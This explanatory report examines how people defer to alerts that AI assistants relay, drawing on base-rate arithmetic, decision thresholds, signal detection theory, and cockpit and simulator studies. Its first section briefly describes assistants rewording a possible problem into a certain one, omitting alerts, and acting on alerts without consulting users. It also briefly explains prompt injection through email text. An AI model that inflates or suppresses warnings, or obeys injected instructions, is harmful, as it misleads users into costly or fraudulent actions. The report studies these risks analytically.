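# How much people defer to alerts relayed by trusted AI assistants

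## What is an alert relayed by an AI assistant?

An alert is a message that something may be wrong and may need action. Smoke alarms, aircraft cockpits, hospital computers and banks all issue them. A relayed alert reaches a person through an AI assistant, a program that reads the person's email, records or security feeds and reports what needs attention. The assistant may summarise the original message, reword it or rank it against others. Sometimes there is no original message, and the assistant writes the alert itself.

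Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for a summary of their inbox every morning, and one morning the summary opens with "Your bank account is compromised. You must act now." The user has not seen whatever email prompted the warning. They can act on it at once, check it first, or ignore it. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how people choose between these options when a warning comes from a cockpit or a hospital computer, but such measurements have only just begun for AI assistants.

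### From source to action

An alert passes from a source to the assistant and then to the user, who may act on it. Suppose a bank's fraud system detects a login from an unfamiliar phone and emails the user to report a sign-in from a new device, adding that they can ignore the message if it was them. That email is the source. The assistant processes it along with forty others and writes a summary. The user reads the summary and decides what to do, such as call the bank, change a password, move money or do nothing.

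Errors can enter anywhere along this chain. The fraud system may have mistaken a customer's new phone for a thief's, or a thief may have written the email. The assistant may report a possible problem as a certain one. The choice of action also matters, because opening the bank's own app takes two minutes whether the alert is right or wrong, while calling a phone number that came with the alert can give a criminal access to the account.

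How much the assistant contributes to an alert varies a lot. In the simplest case, it shows the user the original message, such as an email from a bank, so any mistake in the wording was there before the assistant relayed it.

An assistant that ranks messages changes their order but not their wording. If it puts an email from the bank at the top of the list, above newsletters and a dentist's message, that position marks the email as urgent. A different ranking could have put the same email at the bottom, where the user would be less likely to see it.

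Rewording an alert can change its content. The bank reported a sign-in and said it might be harmless, but the assistant wrote in its summary that the account was compromised. The assistant added both the certainty and the "must act now," and the user cannot tell this from the summary.

An assistant can also generate an alert of its own. If it has access to card payments as well as email, it might connect a password-reset message with two unfamiliar purchases and conclude that someone has broken in. The conclusion may be sound, but there is no notice from the bank, so a user who wants to check must look at the account itself. An alert's provenance is where it came from and what happened to it on the way.

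Assistants can reword and generate text because they run on large language models. A large language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict what text comes next. Its makers then train it further to follow instructions. To summarise an inbox, the model takes in the emails and the user's request together and writes a new passage, a word or part of a word at a time, so the summary can include a word such as "compromised" that appears in none of the emails. Because the model takes in emails and requests together, an attacker can also put text in an email to get the system to treat it as an instruction. This is called prompt injection.

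Real products blend these cases. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes an inbox overview page that he had Muse, Meta's personal agent, build. The page lists the emails that need a reply, with any deadlines, as a checklist. It also tracks what he is waiting to hear from other people, which he never asked for. The page combines items that were selected, reworded or generated, and a user has no particular reason to notice which are which.

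### Where assistants relay alerts today

Email has the widest reach. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* reports that Gmail has 3 billion users and announces free AI summaries of long threads, beginning with English speakers in the United States. In November, Google began adding the summaries to school and work accounts that still lacked them, making them available to all adult users of Workspace, its office suite, and on by default (Google, 2026). The number of people who read the summaries must be well below 3 billion. Google has also built an AI Inbox that ranks messages, and it gives the example of a bill due tomorrow rising to the top. *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the AI Inbox was reaching Workspace customers in October, but only English speakers in the US.

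Personal agents go further, since they bring things up unasked and can act as well as report. Meta unveiled Muse on 8 September 2026 as an agent that sends emails, books travel and makes payments (Revell, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*). Six weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The number of accounts overstates how many people use Muse. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, drawing on internal data from some weeks after the launch, reported that just over 3 million people prompted Muse at least once a week and just over 4 million used it in some way.

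Until recently, OpenAI's rival agents, Dots, were part of a $100-a-month plan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that they became available to $20 subscribers and launched in Europe on 2 December. A cautious estimate for late 2026 is that several million people, most of them in North America, use a personal agent every week. That is still a small share of AI use. In February, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more.

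Because these agents can send messages and spend money, they sometimes act on an alert without consulting the user. An agent with the right access could freeze the bank card by itself, in which case the user's only decision was to grant that access weeks earlier.

Hospitals keep notes, test results and prescriptions in electronic record systems, which have long interrupted doctors with warnings about allergies and drug interactions. Vendors are now adding language models that summarise a patient's chart. If the chart contains an alert about a dangerous potassium result, the summary either relays the alert or omits it.

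The remaining setting is the security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for intruders. Estimates of AI use in these teams conflict. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a Dropzone AI survey in which 39% of respondents had AI in full production for work such as incident response. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports research by the security firm Flashpoint that found active deployment at only 25% of security teams. Dropzone sells AI to these teams, so the lower number deserves at least equal weight. Dropzone's survey also found that 55% of security alerts are never investigated and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every alert. Even if these figures somewhat overstate the problem, they explain the appeal of a machine that decides which alerts a human sees.

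### Ways of going wrong

Deference means acting on what an assistant reports, or on its silence, without checking independently. Much of it is harmless and even sensible, since checking every line of an email summary would take at least as long as reading the emails. Harmful deference occurs when the assistant is wrong and a feasible check would have shown it. In the bank example, the person could check the bank's own app in a couple of minutes.

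Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two kinds of error. A commission error is following automation that is wrong. For example, nothing has happened to the user's bank account, but the user believes the assistant's summary and moves their savings to a "safe" account that belongs to a fraudster. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, a thief is in the account and the bank has sent a notice, but the assistant leaves it out of the summary and the user does nothing. Siegler jokingly predicts that people will soon routinely excuse such errors by saying their AI agent didn't flag the problem.

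Many of these errors come from automation bias. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) quotes a standard definition of this bias, the use of an automated cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a user might have the bank's app on the same phone as the summary but not open it, because the summary seems to settle the matter. Institutions can make the same mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People accepted the system's figures even though a software error was a much more likely explanation.

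Complacency means watching an automated system less closely than its real failure rate calls for, and it builds up over time. Kahn and colleagues treat this loss of vigilance as part of automation bias, but one can occur without the other. A user may weigh today's alert carefully and still have stopped, months ago, checking for things the system failed to flag. Siegler's account shows how the habit forms. At first he did not trust the agents and kept checking his inbox himself, but a few months later he was content to leave it to them. Whether that counts as complacency depends on how often the agents miss something important. If they almost never do, he is right to stop checking, but he has also lost his best way of finding out how often they do.

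Two more terms, compliance and reliance, describe behaviour without judging it. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, as when a user rings the bank after reading the summary. Reliance is assuming that all is well when no alert sounds, as when a user hasn't looked at their account for a month because no summary mentioned it. The same person can be low on one and high on the other. After a run of false bank alerts, someone may ignore the next one (a decline in compliance called alert fatigue) and still take a morning without alerts as proof that their money is safe.

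### Right or wrong, followed or not

An alert is either right or wrong, and the user either follows it or does not. For the bank example that gives these outcomes:

| | User follows the alert | User does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Account really is compromised | User locks the account in time | Thief empties the account |
| Account is safe | User loses an hour, or sends money to a fraudster | Nothing happens |

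The top right of the table is as much a failure as the bottom left, where discussions of over-trust in AI tend to focus, and it may harm the account holder just as much. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, so it did not intervene. The driver had also ignored several correct alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Kahn and colleagues count the US Navy's Aegis combat system as a case in which bias against automation did harm.

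A warning label that makes users doubt every alert will reduce commission errors, in which people act on false alerts, but it will also leave more real break-ins unanswered. The label only raises the response threshold, the amount of evidence people need before they act. A better remedy makes both failures rarer by improving discrimination, the ability to tell right alerts from wrong ones. Researchers can't distinguish these two effects if they report only how many people followed a false alert.

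The two failures, acting on a false alert and ignoring a true one, generally do different amounts of harm. Spending an hour on hold with the bank is much better than losing everything in the account, so it can be right to act on an alert that is probably false. A short formula makes this exact. Warranted trust is a willingness to act that matches how often an assistant's alerts are right and how much harm the errors do. It can differ between assistants, and for the same assistant it can differ between alerts about bank fraud and alerts about dentist appointments.

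### Why the evidence comes from cockpits and hospitals

Muse is three months old, and most of what we know about how people treat automated warnings comes from aviation and medicine, where they have been routine for decades and mistakes can kill people. Both fields are also easy to study, because a flight simulator can give every pilot the same false warning at the same moment, and a hospital's record system logs each alert and what the clinician did next.

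The people in these studies are unusual. Pilots and clinicians train for years, partly on what their warnings mean, whereas a Gmail user finds a summary at the top of a thread because the feature was on by default. Drivers are more like users of AI assistants. Kahn and colleagues note that car owners may learn of new automation from written notes with a software update, with no exam or certification, and can start misusing it after only a few encounters. For commission errors, at least, it is uncertain whether the public or pilots defer more. Training teaches pilots to obey certain warnings immediately, and Kahn and colleagues find that interface design contributes to automation bias even among pilots.

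The systems also differ in scope. A cockpit warning that the ground is too close has one job, and an airline can learn how often it is wrong. Language models are general-purpose systems, which Bengio and colleagues define by the wide variety of tasks they can perform. They describe the performance of these systems as "jagged", meaning strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easier ones. A user who has found an assistant reliable at sorting newsletters has therefore not learned much about how well it recognises bank fraud. People still seem inclined to generalise. Seymour and colleagues review earlier experiments in which participants treated AI agents as a single, unified intelligence despite evidence to the contrary.

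A pilot who doubts a warning can often compare it with other instruments. Someone who doubts a relayed bank alert can check the bank's app, which is just as good for this purpose, and usually has more time than a pilot on final approach. It is less clear whether people will check. Seymour and colleagues watched 20 participants, all recruited at one London university, use Microsoft's assistant Copilot in a web browser to look up information and plan a day out. Participants found answers with citations more trustworthy but felt little need to open the links, and when they did check facts, they often went to the same sources the assistant had used. The study was small and involved no alerts, so we can't use it to estimate how often people would check one. In the bank example, the equivalent would be to check the assistant's summary by rereading the email behind it. That would show whether the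 summary was accurate, but not whether the bank had sent the email.

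## When is it right to act on a relayed alert?

Whether to act on an alert depends on how likely it is to be true and how much harm would come from acting on a false alert or ignoring a true one. A short calculation can combine these factors.

### The share of alerts that are true

Suppose an assistant monitors 10,000 events on its users' bank accounts, such as sign-ins and payments, and thieves are behind 100 of them, a base rate of 1 in 100. The assistant raises an alert for 95% of the real problems (its hit rate) and 5% of the 9,900 harmless events (its false-alarm rate). That produces 95 true alerts and 495 false ones, so only about 16% of the 590 alerts are true.

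Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, that is 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 0.161.

An assistant that is right about 95% of break-ins and 95% of harmless events can still give mostly false alerts if break-ins are rare. Axelsson (2000) gives a starker example in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test for it is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even a sensitive collision alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming, because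 collisions are so rare.

When real problems are rare, the share of alerts that are true depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the miss rate. If the assistant caught every break-in instead of 95% of them, that share would rise only from 16% to 17%. Cutits false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead, and the share would rise to 49%. Axelsson gave the example of a small computer network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be true.

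The assistant's silence is far more reliable than its alerts. In the bank example, it raises no alert for 9,410 events, and only 5 of those (about 1 in 1,900) are break-ins.

The hit rate and false-alarm rate of a relayed alert depend on every step from the bank's warning to the assistant's summary. An assistant can raise the share of true alerts by filtering out weak warnings, but merely rewriting "this may be harmless" as "your account is compromised" leaves that share at 16% and makes it harder for the user to guess.

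### What mistakes cost

A user may still be right to act on an alert that has a 16% chance of being true. Suppose acting on a false alert wastes an hour of the user's time, while missing a real break-in is as bad as losing 20 hours.

If the chance of a real problem is p, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 1, because the hour is wasted only when the alert is false. Ignoring has an expected loss of p × 20. Acting is better when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 4.8%). At 16%, the expected loss is 0.84 from acting and 3.22 from ignoring. The user should act, even though about five alerts in six are false.

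Medical researchers derived the same kind of rule decades ago for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, report that doctors have not widely used it, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones seen in practice. In the classic version, the doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds

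1 ÷ (1 + B/H)

where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Putting in 20 for B and 1 for H gives 1/21 again.

Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the threshold should reflect differences in how people weigh benefits and harms. Someone who hates dealing with their bank might count a wasted hour as two. That would raise their threshold to 1/11, which is still below 16%, so they should still act. Ignoring the alert would be the better choice only if they counted the hour as nearly four. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same harm twice. The "problem" in the formula has to be something like a thief having the password, rather than the loss of money that acting is meant to prevent.

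### When to check first

So far the user could only act on the alert or ignore it, but they can also check it first. We assume for now that the check is perfect, meaning it always gives the right answer in time. The user then acts only on real problems, and the only loss comes from the check itself.

Checking is therefore best when the effort it takes is less than both the expected loss from acting blindly (0.84) and the expected loss from ignoring the alert (3.22). In the bank example, the smaller loss is equivalent to 50 minutes. Opening the bank's app takes two minutes, so the user should check. If checking required a two-hour trip to a branch, the user should act without checking.

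By the same rule, a check that takes c hours is better than ignoring the alert when p is above c/20, and better than acting without checking when p is below 1 − c. A half-hour check is therefore worth doing when p is between 2.5% and 50%. For a two-minute check, the range is about 0.2% to 97%, which covers nearly every alert that anyone would hesitate over. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived the same pair of limits for medical tests. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower limit, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between.

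The rule also applies when there is no alert. The chance that a given event with no alert is a break-in is about 0.05%, so the expected loss is 20 hours times 0.05%, or about 38 seconds, which doesn't justify a two-minute check. If a missed break-in cost 200 hours instead of 20, the expected loss would be more than six minutes, and checking would be worthwhile. Checking an account only after an alert may therefore be sensible or careless, depending on how much money is in it.

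Real checks are imperfect. If a check missed one real problem in ten, the misses would add 0.32 to its expected loss, and it would be worth doing only if it took less than about half an hour. Some checks, such as rereading the email behind the summary, miss real problems much more often than that.

### Adding an attacker

A false alert wastes at most an hour in this example, but a planted one can do far more harm. Suppose a user who acts on a planted alert loses 50, by sending money to a fraudster, and one who ignores it loses nothing. Let q be the share of alerts that attackers planted. The rest are as before, with 16% of them true.

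The expected loss per alert is then:

- following without checking: 50q + 0.84(1 − q)
- ignoring: 3.22(1 − q)

Following every alert and ignoring every alert do equally well when 50q = 2.38(1 − q), where q is the share of alerts that attackers plant. This gives q = 2.38 ÷ 52.38, or about 4.5%. If attackers plant more than about one alert in 22, a user who follows every alert does worse than one who ignores them all, even counting the break-ins that result from ignoring real alerts.

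Checking becomes much more valuable when there is an attacker. At the 4.5% point, following alerts and ignoring them each lose about 3.1 hours per alert, so a perfect check is worth doing even if it takes three hours. Without an attacker, it was worth doing only if it took less than 50 minutes. The check has to be independent of the alert, which rules out calling a phone number that came with it.

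The figure of 50 also depends on what the user does. If they respond to every alert by opening the bank's own app and freezing their card, a planted alert does no more harm than an ordinary false one. Following alerts is then better than ignoring them until attackers have planted about 70% of them. So an alert that justifies freezing a card may fall far short of justifying moving money.

In practice nobody knows q, and it won't stay constant. Break-ins happen at some rate whether or not people respond to alerts, but attackers can send more planted alerts if the first ones work. They can also take advantage of ordinary false alarms. Axelsson repeats security lore, dating back to at least 1948, that a burglar should test an alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to it going off for no reason.

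### How researchers measure deference

To find out how closely people follow these rules, researchers need to count how often people act on correct alerts and how often they act on incorrect ones. Much of the research on AI advice uses different terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes accepting incorrect advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. Here "reliance" has a broader meaning than assuming that all is well when no alert sounds.

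Whether a person acted because of an alert is also hard to observe. If a user suspected a break-in before the alert arrived, their call to the bank doesn't show that the alert made any difference. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes this point about AI advice in general: when person and AI already agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Many researchers therefore ask people for a first judgement, show them the advice, then ask again. That suits a doctor looking at a scan, but a person reading an inbox summary usually hasn't formed a view beforehand. For inbox alerts, it would be better to compare people who received the alert with similar people who did not.

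When the judgement is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a user puts the chance of a break-in at 10%, the assistant puts it at 90%, and the user settles on 50%. The user has moved 40 of the 80 percentage points between the two estimates, so the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

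*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Bailey and colleagues describe 50% as rational, which is right for two people who are about equally accurate and whose errors are independent. But an assistant that has read all of a user's email may have far more information than a user who has read none of it, and it could then be sensible for the user to move almost all the way towards its advice.

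The measure can be unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes. For example, someone who starts at 88%, hears 90% and ends at 85% has a weight of −1.5. Average weights can also mislead. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that an average weight of 0.3 could come from a person who adopts the advice completely on 30% of trials and ignores it on the rest. In their experiment, though, 89 people estimated proportions of coloured pixels with a machine's help, and most seemed to average their own estimates with the machine's.

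The main drawback of using the weight of advice for alerts is that people either act or don't, and a small change in belief can be enough to change that decision. A user who moves from 1% to 10% after an assistant puts the chance at 90% has a weight of only 0.1, but has still crossed the 4.8% threshold and should act. The weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the advice was good.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, handles both problems. The theory assumes that every alert gives the user some impression of being genuine. Correct alerts give a stronger impression on average than false ones, but the two ranges overlap a lot. The distance between the two averages is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which measures discrimination. The response threshold is how strong the impression has to be before the user acts.

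Researchers calculate both from the two rates of following. They convert each rate to a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve, where 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 90% becomes 1.28. Then:

d′ = z(rate of following right alerts) − z(rate of following wrong alerts)

The usual measure of the threshold, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z-scores. A negative c means the person is quick to act, and a positive c means they are reluctant. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z-score, so researchers adjust them slightly. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which used d′ to measure how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, added 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. With that adjustment, a person who followed all 20 correct alerts would score 20.5 out of 21.

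Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this approach to ten datasets in which 1,229 people made decisions with an AI adviser on matters from skin cancer to fake headlines. People who disagreed with the AI adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.4. They were also reluctant to change their minds. In these disagreements, the AI was right about 62% of the time and the participants' final answers were right only about 52% of the time, so they would have done better by always switching to the AI's answer.

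### Better judgement or general distrust

Suppose a company wants its users to stop following wrong alerts. A typical user now follows 90% of right alerts and 60% of wrong ones. The company tries two interventions, and both reduce the share of wrong alerts the user follows to 30%. The user still follows 70% of right alerts with intervention A and 88% with intervention B.

The last two columns of this table apply the earlier costs to 100 alerts, first with no attacker and then with five of the alerts planted. We assume that the user falls for planted alerts as often as for other wrong ones.

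| | Follows right alerts | Follows wrong alerts | d′ | c | Hours lost, no attacker | Hours lost, 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 | 83 | 228 |
| Intervention A | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 | 122 | 191 |
| Intervention B | 88% | 30% | 1.70 | −0.33 | 64 | 136 |

Intervention A leaves d′ almost unchanged. The user becomes less willing to act on any alert but no better at telling right alerts from wrong ones. With no attacker, this leaves the user worse off, because they lose more time to the extra break-ins they miss than they save by acting on fewer alerts. Intervention B raises d′ to 1.7, and the user loses less time whether or not there is an attacker.

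General distrust sometimes helps. When five in every hundred alerts are planted, even intervention A is an improvement, because each planted alert does so much damage. But B is still much better, and its benefit doesn't depend on guessing correctly how many attackers there are.

Suppose an intervention reduces the rate at which people follow wrong alerts from 60% to 30%. It may have helped them tell right alerts from wrong ones, or it may have made them less willing to follow any alert. A study that showed people only wrong alerts would get the same result either way. To distinguish the two effects, researchers would need to include right alerts as well and report how often people followed each kind.

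This has caused problems in research on misinformation. *Bad News* is an online game meant to help players spot manipulative content. One early experiment showed people both true and false tweets but left the true ones out of its report. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023), two other researchers, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, restored the true tweets and reanalysed the data along with four other datasets. They found that the games had changed how readily people called things false without improving their ability to tell true from false. A new experiment in the same paper gave similar results. In *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025), Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used Indian headlines and also found no evidence that players got better at telling true from false.

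*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (2022), however, reports two large experiments in which players did get better at telling manipulative from non-manipulative content. But players in the first experiment also came to see real news as slightly less reliable, and in the second, playing made real news seem more reliable for one set of items and less reliable for another.

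Studies of language models have found a similar pattern. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people a language model's advice on logic questions and estimation tasks, and tested three ways of discouraging blind acceptance. People accepted wrong advice less often, but in general they did not get better at deciding when to accept advice. This result looks more like intervention A than B.

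### Is it really bias?

Some researchers have long objected to calling any of this bias. If an aid is usually right and checking takes effort, following it without checking may be the best policy, even though it will sometimes lead to mistakes. The human-factors researchers Moray and Inagaki made a version of this argument in 2000, and *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) repeats their point that nobody can judge whether people rely too much on a system without first working out how much checking would be optimal. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that calling behaviour complacent just blames the operator for failing to detect a signal.

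The objection is a good one, because a sensible policy can still lead to some harmful deference. A user who would have to make a two-hour trip to the branch to check an alert should act on every alert without checking, even though they will be wrong 84% of the time. An experimenter who shows them a single false alert will record a commission error, but the user has done nothing unreasonable. The total harm can still be large enough to justify making alerts easier to check, whether or not anyone is at fault.

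The idea also applies to attention, which is scarce too. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions "resource-rational" explanations, in which people accept a model's output unchecked because verifying it would take more time and thought than they have. This is plausible for someone with forty emails to get through before work. But it could explain any skipped check, since a researcher can always suppose that the check seemed to require too much time or thought.

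Researchers can test whether people defer to alerts rationally or out of bias by changing the effort of checking or the stakes and seeing how people respond. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) states that a rational agent verifies only if the benefit outweighs the effort, and describes automation bias as skipping verification regardless. Someone who follows this rule will check more when checking gets easier, when mistakes become more harmful, or when they learn that the assistant is less accurate than they thought. Someone who is biased will change their behaviour too little or not at all. The clearest test is a check that takes no effort. If the bank's app is open next to the alert and shows that no one has signed in, saving effort can't explain why a person still believes the alert.

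One large experiment gives some support to both sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes a study in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, as we would expect if people defer to save effort. But people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer, which effort alone doesn't explain. They may have overestimated how accurate the suggestions were, rather than refusing to think.

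Experiments can also compare people with an ideal decision-maker. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid participants to judge whether statements were true, with predictions from GPT-4o to help them. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, consistent with the checking rule, since a check is worth less when the answer is already nearly certain. Overall, though, they gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. When the AI was confident, they would have made fewer mistakes by simply following it. People who read an inbox summary may have no information of their own to be overconfident about, so they may not give the AI too little weight.

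Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) go furthest in separating the possible mistakes in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They first calculate the best score a perfectly rational person could get by choosing between their own first answer and the AI's. They then calculate the best score for a rational person who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did. The gap between these two scores is the loss from following the AI too much or too little. The gap between the second score and the participants' real score is the loss from following it on the wrong occasions.

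Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Almost all of the participants' shortfall from the ideal came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. Very little came from following the AI more often than was ideal, which the original researchers had suspected was the problem, so persuading participants to trust it less would have gained them almost nothing. The ideal is demanding, because it assumes someone who knows how often the AI and the person are each right on every kind of question.

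## How often do pilots follow false warnings?

People choosing between an AI's answer and their own often can't tell which is more likely to be right. Experiments on cockpit warnings mostly avoid this problem, because pilots can glance at other instruments to see whether a warning is true. Following a false warning without checking those instruments is a clear case of harmful deference.

### Engine fires that were not there

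In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The trade publication Aviation Today describes the set-up. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While the pilots were preparing, the researchers reminded them that an engine fire would also show up on five other indicators. In flight, the main alerting display showed a fire warning, but the other indicators showed no sign of a fire.

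*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, describes research in which every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire message. Afterwards, 67% remembered seeing supporting signs that had never appeared. Yet on a questionnaire, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. They also missed problems that the automation failed to flag, at rates of up to 55%.

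Shutting the engine down at once may be good policy, because fire warnings are nearly always right and a four-engine aircraft flies well on three. This is a weaker defence of these pilots, though, because their own rule, according to the questionnaire, was to look for a second sign. If they would also have shut down the engine for every real fire, as seems likely, their discrimination on this warning was zero and their response threshold was extremely low.

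The false memories are a problem for anyone who studies AI assistants by asking people whether they checked an alert. Some people who didn't check will sincerely report that they did, so a log of what they opened is much better evidence.

In an earlier experiment, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), crews dealt with a simulated engine shutdown using either a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. When the checklist sensed the state of the aircraft by itself, 75% of crews followed its wrong advice and shut down an engine, while 25% of crews using paper also shut one down. The automation therefore raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points. The researchers also compared crews who worked from a checklist with crews who worked from memory, and concluded that memorised steps discourage people from gathering information too. The danger may therefore come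 from anything that makes a procedure more automatic, not only from computers.

### A faulty aid beside perfect gauges

The most informative of these experiments used students rather than pilots. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, details a study that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty undergraduates each sat alone at a simplified flight display and did three jobs at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with the symbol for their aircraft, which took constant attention. They watched a map and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker. They also watched gauges, pressing one button if a single gauge entered its red zone and another if three did together.

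Half of the students also had an automated aid, which announced these events and told the students what to do. There were 100 events over eight flights of about eight minutes each. The aid missed six of them, and six other times it gave a wrong directive, such as announcing that a gauge was in the red when it wasn't. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. At the end, every student with the aid still remembered that the gauges were always right.

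Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. One student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid didn't flag, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall:

| Average number correct | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
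| Ordinary events (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events the aid failed to flag (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Wrong directives from the aid (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without an aid never saw the six wrong directives, and their total adds up only if all six counted as correct. The aid's users therefore gave about 11 more correct responses than the other students on ordinary events and about 6 fewer where the aid was faulty. If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, and every mistake mattered equally, the aid would stop being useful once it was faulty on about one event in five.

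Students in the experiment responded correctly to 94% of the events on which the aid was right and followed 65% of its wrong directives. If we treat both figures as rates of following, discrimination (d′) was roughly 1.2 and c was about −1.0. These values are close to those of the imaginary user in the previous section, who followed 90% of right alerts and 60% of wrong ones. The gauges were in plain view and never wrong, so a student who checked them every time would have had almost perfect discrimination.

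On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy. It flagged 94% of events, and 94% of its directives were right, but they put both figures at about 82%. They followed the aid even though they thought it was wrong nearly one time in five and knew that the gauges on the same screen were always right. Excessive faith in the aid's accuracy therefore can't be the whole reason. Checking the gauges also took some attention away from the joystick task, and a later section compares this with other explanations.

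A second experiment in Skitka's report, with 144 students who flew alone or in pairs, found similar errors. On average, the students followed 3.25 of six wrong directives (54%) and missed 1.85 of six unflagged events.

### Wrong advice about ice

A student who followed a wrong directive only pressed the wrong button, but an experiment on icing shows that the result can be much worse when wrong advice affects how a pilot handles the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, but the two recoveries are nearly opposite. Pilots often can't see the tail, so they have to work out which problem they have.

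*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) summarises Sarter and Schroeder's test of a computer aid for dealing with icing. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches to landing in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. The aid was right 70% of the time.

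Pilots without the aid stalled in 30% of cases. Those with the aid stalled in 18% when it was right and 89% when it was wrong, so wrong advice raised the stall rate about five times as much as correct advice lowered it. By these figures, pilots using an aid that was right 70% of the time would stall in about 39% of cases and would be safer without it. The aid would need to be right about 83% of the time just to match the 30% stall rate of pilots without it. That is close to the four-in-five figure from the student task, but this may be a coincidence, since a stall is a far more serious mistake than a missed button press.

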